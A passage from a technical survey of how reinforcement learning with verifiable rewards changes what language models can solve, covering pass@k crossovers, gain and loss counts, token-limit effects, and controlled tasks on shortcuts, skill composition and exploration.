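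The software drew each token only from the most likely candidates that together held 95% of the probability. A solution that needs a less likely token can't appear under that rule in any number of tries, so a problem counted as "unsolved" here may still have a solution that the model could produce without the cutoff.

### Counting gains and losses

A model can solve new problems and still score lower over many tries, if it loses more problems than it gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, count the two separately. They begin with the set of correct responses that a model could realistically produce, which they call its empirical support:

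$$\mathrm{supp}_\epsilon(\pi) = \{\, y : r(y) = 1 \ \text{and}\ \pi(y \mid x) > \epsilon \,\}$$

Without the threshold ε, the definition would be useless, because a language model gives every text some probability above zero. The paper argues that training can't reward a correct response whose probability is far below ε, because it samples only a limited number of responses. The base model's support therefore limits which responses training can reinforce. This argument is sound for a single update, but over many updates probability can gradually spread beyond that support, which the paper allows for.

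The researchers counted all responses that reached the same verified answer as one, so for a problem with a single answer, they measured whether each model solved it at least once. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 tries in mathematics and between 1,024 and 16,384 on other tests, which included science questions, factual questions and logic puzzles.

| Trained model | Both models solve | Only trained model | Only base model | Neither |
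|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Even two identical models would differ on some problems by chance. For example, a model with a 1 in 4,096 success rate on a problem has a 37% chance of never solving it in 4,096 tries. Chance should produce about as many losses as gains, so a large imbalance suggests a real difference. ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains are far too uneven to be due to chance, but Phi-4's 23 losses and 16 gains could be.

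At the largest sampling budgets, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 93.3% of problems in 8,192 tries and ProRL solved 83.3%, a difference of three problems. With that many tries, even random guesses would almost certainly include the right AIME answer. Neither model guesses at random, since both would then score near 100%, but lucky guesses could still explain some of the three-problem difference.

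The gains should also be interpreted carefully, because in two of the puzzle tasks where ProRL solved new problems, the base model had some of the skill but often failed to follow the required answer format.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of more training in general. Over 256 tries on six mathematics tests, fine-tuning gained 101 problems and lost 50, while DAPO gained 48 and lost 112. On Minerva alone, DAPO gained 12 and lost 34, and coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about once in 600 times. The comparison isn't quite even, since fine-tuning copies written solutions, which contain much more information than a right-or-wrong score. The result agrees with the distillation experiment.

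Losses also seem to accumulate as training continues. When the researchers trained a 1.5B model with DAPO, the share of OlympiadBench competition problems it solved at least once in 256 tries fell from 88.0% to 86.5% after 120 steps and to 79.7% after 300. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through a run. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it also stopped solving a growing number of others. Some of the gains are presumably due to chance, because the base model would also solve some of those problems if it got another 256 tries.

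### Which crossovers are real?

Most of this evidence consists of two curves that cross on a plot. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks how often such a crossing would survive a proper statistical test. The usual estimate of pass@k comes from n sampled answers, of which c are right:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimates for k = 100 and k = 101 use the same answers, so their errors are correlated. If the sample is unlucky for the trained model, a whole stretch of its curve will be too low. Separate error bars at each k don't show this correlation.

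Chen Yang instead takes the difference between the two models on each problem, averages it over problems, and puts a band around the whole difference curve that should contain the true curve 95% of the time. The band's width comes from randomly reweighting the problems thousands of times, each time keeping a problem's weight the same at every k. A crossover counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

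The first test covered nine public models on 1,000 problems, with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000, as in earlier work. Four of the models were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, and the curves for all four cross visibly, between k = 25 and k = 74. Only the 7B Qwen model passes the test, because its band drops below zero at k = 114, by less than a tenth of a point. After a correction for testing many models, none passes.

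A test that fails to detect a loss is weak evidence that there is none. For ProRL in this setup, Chen Yang estimates that the test would detect a real loss of the expected size only 21% of the time. Adding problems would improve detection much more than adding tries per problem, because the loss comes from a few percent of problems and 1,000 problems contain only a handful of them. The new test also used MATH problems and problems from a training set, and stopped at k = 128 for the SimpleRL-Zoo models, so it doesn't overturn the 9-point gap on Minerva.

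The token limit turned out to matter a great deal. If a model runs out of tokens before answering, the checker marks the response wrong, and base models run out more often. These are the results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, on the same 1,000 test problems each time:

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
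| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | Curves don't cross |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Curves cross at k = 27, unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported crossover |

A tight token limit hid the base model's advantage here, but it can also favor the base model. On programming problems with a limit of only 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL had more responses cut off than their base model did, and they scored below the base model at every k up to 64.

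For a cleaner test, Chen Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that were in DeepScaleR's training set, and gave each model 128 tries of up to 32,768 tokens. The base models were small Qwen models already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

| Trained model | Lead over base, 1 try | Lead over base, 128 tries | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
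| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Crossovers happen in some models but not all, and the loss with many tries is much smaller than the gain on one try. The 7B results may not hold with more tries. Wu and colleagues found that, with thousands of tries, Skywork-OR1-7B had lost 34 mathematics problems and gained 2. AceReason-Nemotron-7B had lost 9 and gained 5, a difference that could be due to chance.

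### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Chen Yang shows that a problem's starting difficulty doesn't determine whether training helps or hurts. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 tries. ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none. Sampling noise doesn't explain the difference, because when Chen Yang split the tries into two halves, the counts were 53 and 52 out of 64 for the first problem and zero both times for the second. In all 20 datasets in the study, problems with the same starting accuracy ended up much further apart than they would if final accuracy depended only on starting accuracy.

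With rewards of 0 and 1, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, e^{1/β}, on every problem. Two equally hard problems would stay equally hard, and accuracy would not fall on any problem. DeepScaleR and ProRL both trained with a KL penalty, so their drops in accuracy come from training a shared network on limited samples, not from the objective's target.

On the clean benchmark, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 problems (3.1%) that the base model solved at least once in 128 tries and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR newly solved 12 problems and ProRL 11, for a net loss of about 2 percentage points each. Removing each model's 33 lost problems makes its crossover disappear, but at k = 128 this is guaranteed because it deletes every loss and keeps every gain. A better control removed the 33 hardest problems the base model had solved, chosen without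 looking at the trained model's results. The crossover remained, and most of the hard problems improved after training, so hard problems in general don't explain the crossover.

Some of the 33 losses are probably due to chance. The base model solved 27 problems exactly once in 128 tries. If nothing had changed, about ten of those would have gone unsolved in another 128 tries. DeepScaleR failed to solve 16 of them, and ProRL failed to solve 12. But other losses are certainly not due to chance. In ProRL's earlier test, with the 16,000-token limit, 22 problems had dropped to zero correct answers, and 13 of them were still at zero after 4,352 tries each.

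On the locked problems, the trained models tend to repeat the same wrong answer. On the clean benchmark, a single wrong answer accounts for 51% to 58% of responses on these problems, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained models can still solve. About half the time, that answer is also the base model's most common mistake. The failures don't come from running out of tokens or formatting answers badly, because more than 99% of the responses end normally with an answer.

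Giving ProRL the start of a correct solution helps little on locked problems. Chen Yang took nine such problems for which the base model had written a correct solution, and gave ProRL the opening of that solution to continue. With up to 128 correct tokens supplied, none of the continuations reached the right answer. With 2,048 tokens, 2.3% did, and with 4,096, nearly the whole solution in many cases, 17.2% did. Two opening tokens were enough to improve a base model's accuracy on average, but on these problems the tendency toward the wrong answer persists throughout the response. On one problem, the trained model's response identified the overlapping regions that had to be counted, then questioned that step and returned to an answer that ignored them. The model gave that wrong answer in 125 of 128 tries.

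*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that, for problems at the edge of the base model's ability, correct answers are so rare that the groups sampled in training often miss them, and the model settles on a wrong approach before it sees a right one. Chen Yang accepts that this could contribute but rejects the idea that the starting success rate alone determines whether the trained model solves a problem. The clean benchmark further complicates the explanation because DeepScaleR never trained on those problems, so its mistakes on them must have come from updates on other problems.

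### Following the curves to 4,096 tries

Released models differ in data, algorithm and length of training. Chen Yang held the starting point fixed by training one pretrained model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in five ways. Four runs used 100 updates of GRPO, three with groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers respectively and one with a weaker KL penalty. The fifth was supervised fine-tuning on 1,405 problems with written solutions. Each model had 256 tries at each of 3,000 new problems and 4,096 fresh tries at each of the 700 hardest.

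With few tries, all four GRPO models solved more problems than the base model, and the one trained with groups of 8 led by 23 points on one try. They fell behind the base model between 178 and 234 tries and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The fine-tuned model gained only 12 points on one try but never fell behind, and its lead of 24 problems at 4,096 tries is statistically supported. Among the GRPO models, only the one trained with groups of 8 passes the full crossover test.

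The GRPO deficits are therefore small, about half a percent of problems, and they come from short runs on a small model with a limit of 3,072 tokens. The comparison is useful mainly because reinforcement learning and fine-tuning moved the results in opposite directions from the same base model, under the same evaluation.

These runs also show that extrapolating from fewer tries is unreliable. From the first 256 tries, Chen Yang predicted that at k = 4,096 the GRPO model with groups of 4 would be ahead and the fine-tuned model slightly behind. Instead, the GRPO model was behind and the fine-tuned model was ahead. Problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 usually both show zero successes in 256 tries, but over 4,096 tries a model solves the first 98% of the time and the second 4% of the time.

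### Finishing, reliability and reach

Developers usually report accuracy on a single try. Because token limits matter, part of any improvement in that accuracy may come just from finishing the answer within the limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) separates this part from the rest for 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them started from "thinking" models, which already write long reasoning before they answer.

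Let f be the share of responses that finish within the token limit and a the accuracy of those that do. Single-try accuracy is then f × a, and the change from base to trained model splits exactly into two terms:

$$\Delta(f a) = \underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}} - f_{\text{base}})\, a_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}\,(a_{\text{RL}} - a_{\text{base}})}_{\text{reliability}}$$

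Suppose a base model finishes 60% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, while the trained model finishes 90% of the time and is right in 75%. Accuracy rises from 42% to 67.5%. Of that 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points come from finishing more often and 3 from being right more often when it finishes.

The third part is reach, which measures problems that one model solves and the other doesn't. Let U be the problems on which the base model finished all eight of its tries and got every one wrong, and U′ the same for the trained model. With n problems in total and p(q) for a model's single-try accuracy on problem q,

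$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{q \in U} p_{\text{RL}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U'} p_{\text{base}}(q)\right)$$

The subtraction corrects for luck, because either model can fail eight times in a row on a problem it sometimes solves. Shan Yang removes the problems in U from the other two terms and adjusts reliability for the subtracted part, so that the three terms add up to the total change.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. With more tokens, the base models could solve many of the problems on which the trained models had done better at 4,000. On those problems, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44% at the 4,000-token limit, but the base models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

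A fairer comparison uses the token limit from each model's own training. For 16 of the 20 models, the base model finished at least 93% of its responses within that limit. On physics problems, these 16 models gained an average of 3.2 points from greater reliability and 0.2 from finishing more responses. The other four gained 7.8 points from finishing more responses and 0.2 from reliability. The training data was almost entirely mathematics and code, so the physics gains show that improved reliability carries over to a different subject.

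Reach was never more than 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics test sets, and it averaged 0.3 points on the main physics set. Shan Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem:

| What the check found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The base model solved it in 56 more tries | 87 |
| The difference disappeared in newly sampled responses | 22 |
| The answers differed only in form | 9 |
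| Real difference in physics, after resampling | 3 |
| Real difference in physics, from reading 23 further cases | 2 |

The other 21 of those 23 cases didn't hold up either, which leaves 5 of 144, or 3.5%. Two of the five come from ProRL v2, which trained for 3,000 steps.

Reliability gains also seem to come from steps the base model can already produce. In a random sample of problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight tries, a language model identified 26 steps that made the trained model's solutions right. Every one appeared somewhere in the base model's other responses. For 17 of them, the base model's wrong solutions also contained the step but didn't follow it through.

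The strict definition of reach excludes problems that the base model never solved if it ran out of tokens on them at least once. These account for about a tenth of the gain in most models and a third in those whose base models often hit the limit. Even with 64,000 tokens, the base models solved fewer than half of the excluded problems that the trained models got right. Counting the excluded problems as new would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points but leave the other models at about 2 points or less. Reach is also a net figure, so a model that gained as many problems as it lost would score zero. The main physics set contains only problems that a similar base model had sometimes solved, which leaves little room for new ones. On a harder set without that filter, reach was still at most 1.8 points.

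In a separate small experiment, Shan Yang trained an 8B model on physics and supplied knowledge it lacked in five ways, such as hints in the prompt or a teacher's full solution. In the four cases that allowed a fair test, the model did not do measurably better on new problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Practicing repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised success on those problems from 10% to 28% but did not improve success on the others. Training lasted at most 60 updates, so the experiment provides little evidence about long training runs.

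### What one success in a thousand is worth

All of these comparisons depend on what we take a rare success to mean. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an extreme case, a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries, the base model solved every one, which says more about the answers than about the model. They propose counting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given success rate τ. If G(τ) is that share, then

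$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@1 weights all success rates equally, while pass@256 puts 92% of its weight on success rates below 1%, so it mostly measures whether a model is ever right. On five mathematics tasks with test problems unlike the training ones, the base model solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time, and the GRPO model solved 12.0% that reliably. A high threshold favors a model that concentrates its answers, so this result doesn't refute the crossovers, but it does show a large difference in reliability that they leave out.

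Base models also produce more varied answers, so they have more chances to be right by luck. In Chen Yang's controlled runs, the base model produced 18 different answers per problem on average and the GRPO models about 4. Chen Yang considers guessing a minor issue when answers are free-form. That seems mostly right, though many competition answers are small whole numbers, which are easier to guess. The fine-tuned model gave only about 9 different answers per problem and still solved more problems than the base model, so variety alone can't explain the results.

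Another remedy is to count a correct answer only if its reasoning is also correct, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) does. If 3 of 100 answers are correct but only one has sound reasoning, the pass@k formula uses 1 instead of 3. A person can't read thousands of solutions, so an automatic judge has to check the reasoning, and any mistakes it makes will affect the measure.

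Failures are as hard to interpret as successes. If a model fails at a problem 1,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%, so the rate may be 0.2% or zero.

A success rate of 1 in 1,000 is useful if there is a way to recognize the right answer. With unit tests, a developer can generate programs until one passes, which takes about 1,000 tries on average. Without a checker, the usual fallback is to take the most common answer, which will be wrong at this success rate. The model's own confidence can't fully replace a checker. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) considers a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random, and points out that nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If each question has four options and the model knows 60% of the answers, it is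 right 70% of the time, and one in seven of its correct answers is a lucky guess.

For most users, a model that goes from 0.1% to 90% on a problem has become able to solve it, even if pass@1,000 barely moves. Whether a gain counts as reliability or reach also depends on the size of the task. If a job takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it finishes the job about once in a million tries. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in a test of the whole job it would appear never to succeed. Researchers have also built controlled tasks on which reinforcement learning succeeds from near-zero accuracy, so the low reach of these released models isn't a limit on the method itself.

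## When does training reach answers the base model almost never gives?

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out in *MATH-Beyond* that existing base models, given 1,024 tries, already solve nearly every problem in the popular mathematics tests MATH-500 and AIME 2024. These tests leave a trained model little room to solve anything new, so researchers who want to know whether reinforcement learning can go further build their own tasks, where they can confirm that the model fails before training.

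### Partial credit on an unfamiliar puzzle

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bases its main task on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. The paper turns the game into a small programming language, where one kind of instruction removes a color from the front of the tape and branches on it, and another adds a color to the end. The language was new, so no model had seen programs written in it. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the model must write a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given color pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already been fine-tuned, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. After 12,800 failures, we can be 95% confident that its average success rate is below about 0.02%.

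Ordinary GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise, made no progress. Sun and colleagues solved this by training in two stages. In the first, the reward was the share of tests a program passed, so GRPO could learn from the difference between a program that passed four tests out of ten and one that passed six, even though both were wrong. This score stopped rising after about 100 steps, when complete solutions were still very rare. In the second stage, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model reached 100% on the test puzzles.

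Partial credit isn't enough on its own, because a program can pass many tests without being close to a solution. For example, a factory that accepts every tape passes every test where accepting is correct. The first stage helps because it makes complete solutions frequent enough to appear in the second stage's samples. Each training step samples 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles, so a success rate of 0.1% produces at least one complete solution in about half the steps.

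Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for networks that suddenly generalize long after they have memorized their training data. But accuracy may have been growing gradually before the jump, too slowly to see on a chart. Rare answers gain slowly at first, as in the four-answer example. For a model with one right and one wrong answer, training with exact gradient steps of size 1 takes about 450 steps to raise accuracy from 0.1% to 1% (the match with the experiment's 450 steps is a coincidence), and only about 60 more to reach 90%.

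Two additions made the jump happen earlier. One saved successful programs and put up to three of them back into the group when the same puzzle reappeared. The other showed the model the tests it had failed and let it continue writing. But replaying successful programs slowed final convergence, and adding feedback made training less stable.

Practice on easier puzzles can replace partial credit, but the choice of puzzles matters. After some basic training, Sun and colleagues trained one model on puzzles about matching color patterns and another on puzzles that are about as hard but treat the tape as a binary number. The first model then nearly mastered HAS, which also depends on matching patterns, while the second kept scoring low on it. Even with partial credit, the model never found a complete solution on a harder family called PREPEND, where the share of passed tests rose a little and then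 stalled.

The HAS test puzzles belong to the same family as the training puzzles, so a perfect score shows mastery of one narrow kind of problem. To test transfer, Sun and colleagues trained the same 4B model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside containers. The training problems were basic and covered six separate skills, such as handling a rotating container or adding gravity. The trained model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, but under 10% of hard ones. It scored 60–70% on several combinations of two skills it had practiced only separately, up from almost zero before training. It still scored close to zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as finding special starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills combine easily here because a program can merge two pieces of code.

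### How shortcuts form

Test scores don't show how a model builds its solutions. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task where they could check every step. They invented a language of 20 letters in which a letter can expand into a longer string, and each of these strings contracts back to a single letter. They pretrained a small model from scratch on random chains of these single steps. Then they gave it long strings and rewarded it for contracting each one to the right letter in a valid format.

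The task was difficult because some strings take too many single steps to finish within the 256-token limit, so the model needs shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the model can go from "bae" to "a" in one step. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this merged sequence a macro. A parallel contraction performs independent contractions in the same step. Neither appeared as a single step in the pretraining data.

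In 1,024 tries per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 tries. The experiment shows that the model acquired shortcuts that nobody had demonstrated. It doesn't show that the pretrained model would have failed with a larger token limit, which might have let it solve some of these problems one step at a time, as the "thinking" models in Shan Yang's study did when given more tokens.

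Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single steps, and the model got better at those. Macros began to spread around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500, while parallel contractions increased later. The model discovered new macros fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most of the macros in its answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was reusing a stable set of shortcuts.

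Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems improved faster at first and then leveled off. It also produced many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so an answer can contain a bogus step and still earn full marks. Suppose a group of G answers has n right ones, and k⁺ of the right answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones contain a certain step. Up to a positive factor, GRPO's combined push on that step is

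$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

The study used groups of four answers. If one answer is right and all four contain the same invalid step, GRPO makes the step more likely because of the right answer and less likely by the same amount because of the three wrong ones, so the effects cancel. Rejection fine-tuning discards the three wrong answers and trains the model to reproduce the step. On average, the two methods change the model in the same direction, so the difference must come from learning from a few samples at a time.

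The arrangement of the pretraining data also mattered. When contractions tended to follow one another, shortcuts emerged earlier and in larger numbers. In a control run, the model was trained on about as many contractions but fewer in a row, and it never reliably developed shortcuts. It had learned the single steps but had little practice doing several in sequence.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. They gave the logic gates arbitrary names so that the model couldn't recognize them. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach it what each gate does and how to remove one gate at a time, then trained it using GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that were small enough to simplify one gate at a time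 within the limit, but it rarely solved larger ones even in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, it was tested on 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them in 16 tries. Every step in these solutions was valid.

The researchers also checked which multi-gate shortcuts the model had learned. None of the four in the table appeared in the fine-tuning data. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

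| Shortcut | Needed during GRPO | Circuits where the model applied it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

In the first three shortcuts, the part in parentheses has the same value whatever Y is. The model extended this idea to a case it had never needed in training, but it didn't find the last shortcut, which works for a different reason. Qwen3-4B had surely seen ordinary logic in pretraining, and it may only have needed to learn what the arbitrarily named gates do before it could use that knowledge. The invented language is therefore better evidence that training can build a procedure, while the circuits show that something similar happens in a real language model.

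### Combining skills

Shortcuts of this kind combine steps that the model already knows. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In experiments with functions that transform strings, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that it can if the model already has the individual skills. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman describe their results in *Select and Improve* (2026) as in tension with that finding.

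One study used arithmetic on 11 numbers, with arbitrary symbols in place of the digits. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on simple problems, then ran GRPO on composed problems with three to five parts, where the answer to one part feeds into the next. GRPO improved the model's performance substantially if the fine-tuning data also included two-part problems. Otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

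A related experiment tested whether a model would invent a method it hadn't seen. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. A model can work forward through the operations, which suits the first kind of problem, or backward from the result, which suits the second. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned models on one or both methods, using problems of two to five steps, and then applied GRPO. The table gives single-try accuracy on new problems of six to nine steps.

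| Methods in the fine-tuning data | Before GRPO | After GRPO on 2–5 steps | After GRPO on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned within about 40 steps to pick the right one for each problem, then kept getting better at carrying them out. The models that knew only one method never found the other. The backward-only model reached 96.0% on finding starting numbers but stayed at about 12% on the other kind of problem. Training on harder problems also mattered, since training at the original difficulty made both single-method models slightly worse on long problems.

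Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 8, 2, 9 and 3 make 14 as 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on puzzles with three and four numbers, but removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or extended it to four numbers. The model still learned to solve puzzles with these patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely wrote one that solved the puzzle, even with 512 times the training budget. When trained on a set that included these patterns, the model also solved 68% of five-number puzzles within 32 tries.

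Some combinations were harder to learn than others. When the 1.5B model's last operation on a four-number puzzle was a division, its answers were right 88% of the time with two numbers on each side, 77% with three on the left, and 61% with three on the right. With three on the right, the model has to write the division sign before it has written the complicated part.

The Countdown result and the negative result in *Select and Improve* may be compatible. Every Countdown training puzzle required combining operations, so the model had already practiced combination when it met the new patterns in the held-out puzzles. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model had no examples of one part feeding into another and went straight to problems with at least three parts. It probably solved so few of these that GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. If so, starting GRPO on two-part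 problems might have worked, and the negative result would be due to the size of the jump rather than to combination itself.

A third design compares practice on single skills with practice on combining them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to update data structures, such as lists and search trees. One version practiced single operations, and the other practiced sequences where each operation starts from the previous one's result. Practice on single operations improved performance on them but carried over poorly to sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Practice on sequences improved both. Sequence practice had a slight advantage in this comparison, because both versions trained for the same number of steps and each sequence contains several operations.

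Errors that accumulate over a long sequence explain only part of the difficulty. On a task where the model had to work through several branches and then merge them, it was nearly perfect at the single operations from the start, but after it practiced them, its accuracy on the whole task was still close to zero for larger problems. It also needed to learn how to keep track of earlier results and combine them.

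These findings suggest making training problems by combining existing ones, which Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried in *Composition-RL*. They replace a number in one mathematics problem with an expression that depends on the answer to another. This also makes problems that have become too easy hard enough to be useful again. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a purely pretrained model, on 12,000 MATH problems, every answer it sampled was soon correct for about 75% of them, so it could learn nothing more from those problems.

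Average single-try accuracy on AIME 2024 was 23.3% after GRPO on the original problems and 30.5% after GRPO on composed pairs. It reached 37.9% when training moved gradually from single problems to pairs and then to triples, though some of that gain may come from longer training. These averages show that composition is useful practice, but they don't measure whether it lets the model solve problems that the base model can't solve even in many tries.

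### Why hard problems get left behind

In a training set of mixed difficulty, problems that the model sometimes solves gain the most. Shan Yang measured how much the success rate on each problem rose between one appearance in training and the next. Problems solved in one to six of eight tries gained 16 to 18 percentage points, while those at the extremes gained at most 5. *POPE* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a model keeps sharpening on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

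Many of the neglected problems are within the model's reach. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 tries, but a group of eight samples will contain no right answer 66% of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* points out that if even one of eight samples is right, the model can probably already solve the problem in 256 tries, so training on it will hardly raise pass@256. Almost any increase therefore has to come from problems on which all eight samples fail, and those give GRPO no signal.

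*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that a model can't learn from a problem if hundreds of attempts never produce a right answer. That holds when the model trains directly on the problem and is rewarded only for a fully correct answer. But models could learn to solve the HAS puzzles when they were given partial credit or practiced on related puzzles.

The most direct remedy is to make more attempts at each problem. If the model's success rate on a problem is 1%, a group of 16 samples has about a 15% chance of containing both right and wrong answers, compared with about 92% for a group of 256. *CoScale-RL* (2026) therefore recommends larger groups with a lower learning rate.

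However, larger groups can make rare actions harder to learn when the total number of attempts is fixed. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports 210 training runs on a task with nine rules that the model could learn to switch on. With the same number of attempts, runs with larger groups more often failed to learn a rare action. The best predictor of whether a run succeeded was the expected number of groups containing at least one successful attempt. This is the sum of the base model's pass@k over all the groups in training, with k equal to the group size. For example, with 6,400 attempts and a 2% success rate, groups of 4 would give about 124 groups with a success, but groups of 64 would give only about 73, because several successes often land in the same large group.

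Repetition helped more than this count predicts. With groups of four and a fixed number of groups, the model learned the action in 6 out of 10 runs when each problem appeared once, and in all 10 when each appeared 32 times. This is probably because the success rate on a problem grows as the model practices it, whereas the count is based on a constant rate. The model also learned one action that it hadn't learned in any run on the original budget, when the researchers gave training more chances to sample a success. So when researchers report that reinforcement learning "couldn't discover" something, they may just have stopped training too early.

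Never Give Up, a method by Noukhovitch, Ivison, Lambert and Courville (2026), gives extra attempts only to hard problems. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) compares it with another method, persistent exploration, for finding small details in large images. In that comparison, when every answer in a group fell short of full marks, Never Give Up generated eight fresh attempts half the time. Persistent exploration instead tells the model that its answer was wrong and has it continue from there until it succeeds or runs out of room. Both methods started from a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that had already been fine-tuned and could use a zoom tool.

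| Training | Accuracy on hard images | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 51.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 62.7% |
| Never Give Up | 59.4% | 68.0% |
| Persistent exploration | 66.0% | 70.3% |

Persistent exploration reduced the share of groups with no right answer from 38% to 23%. When the model has looked in the wrong part of an image, continuing the search probably works better than restarting it, because the model can see where it has already looked. The same may not hold for mathematics, where a wrong first step can mislead the rest of a solution. The scores also measure single tries, so the gains could come partly from making occasional successes more reliable.

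### Help from a teacher

If the model never solves a problem, developers can fine-tune it on correct solutions from another source. Cai and colleagues combined this with a curriculum in three rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find out which problems the model could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems, 10 of which it had solved only after more than 32 tries and 10 of which it hadn't solved at all. After that, they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level.

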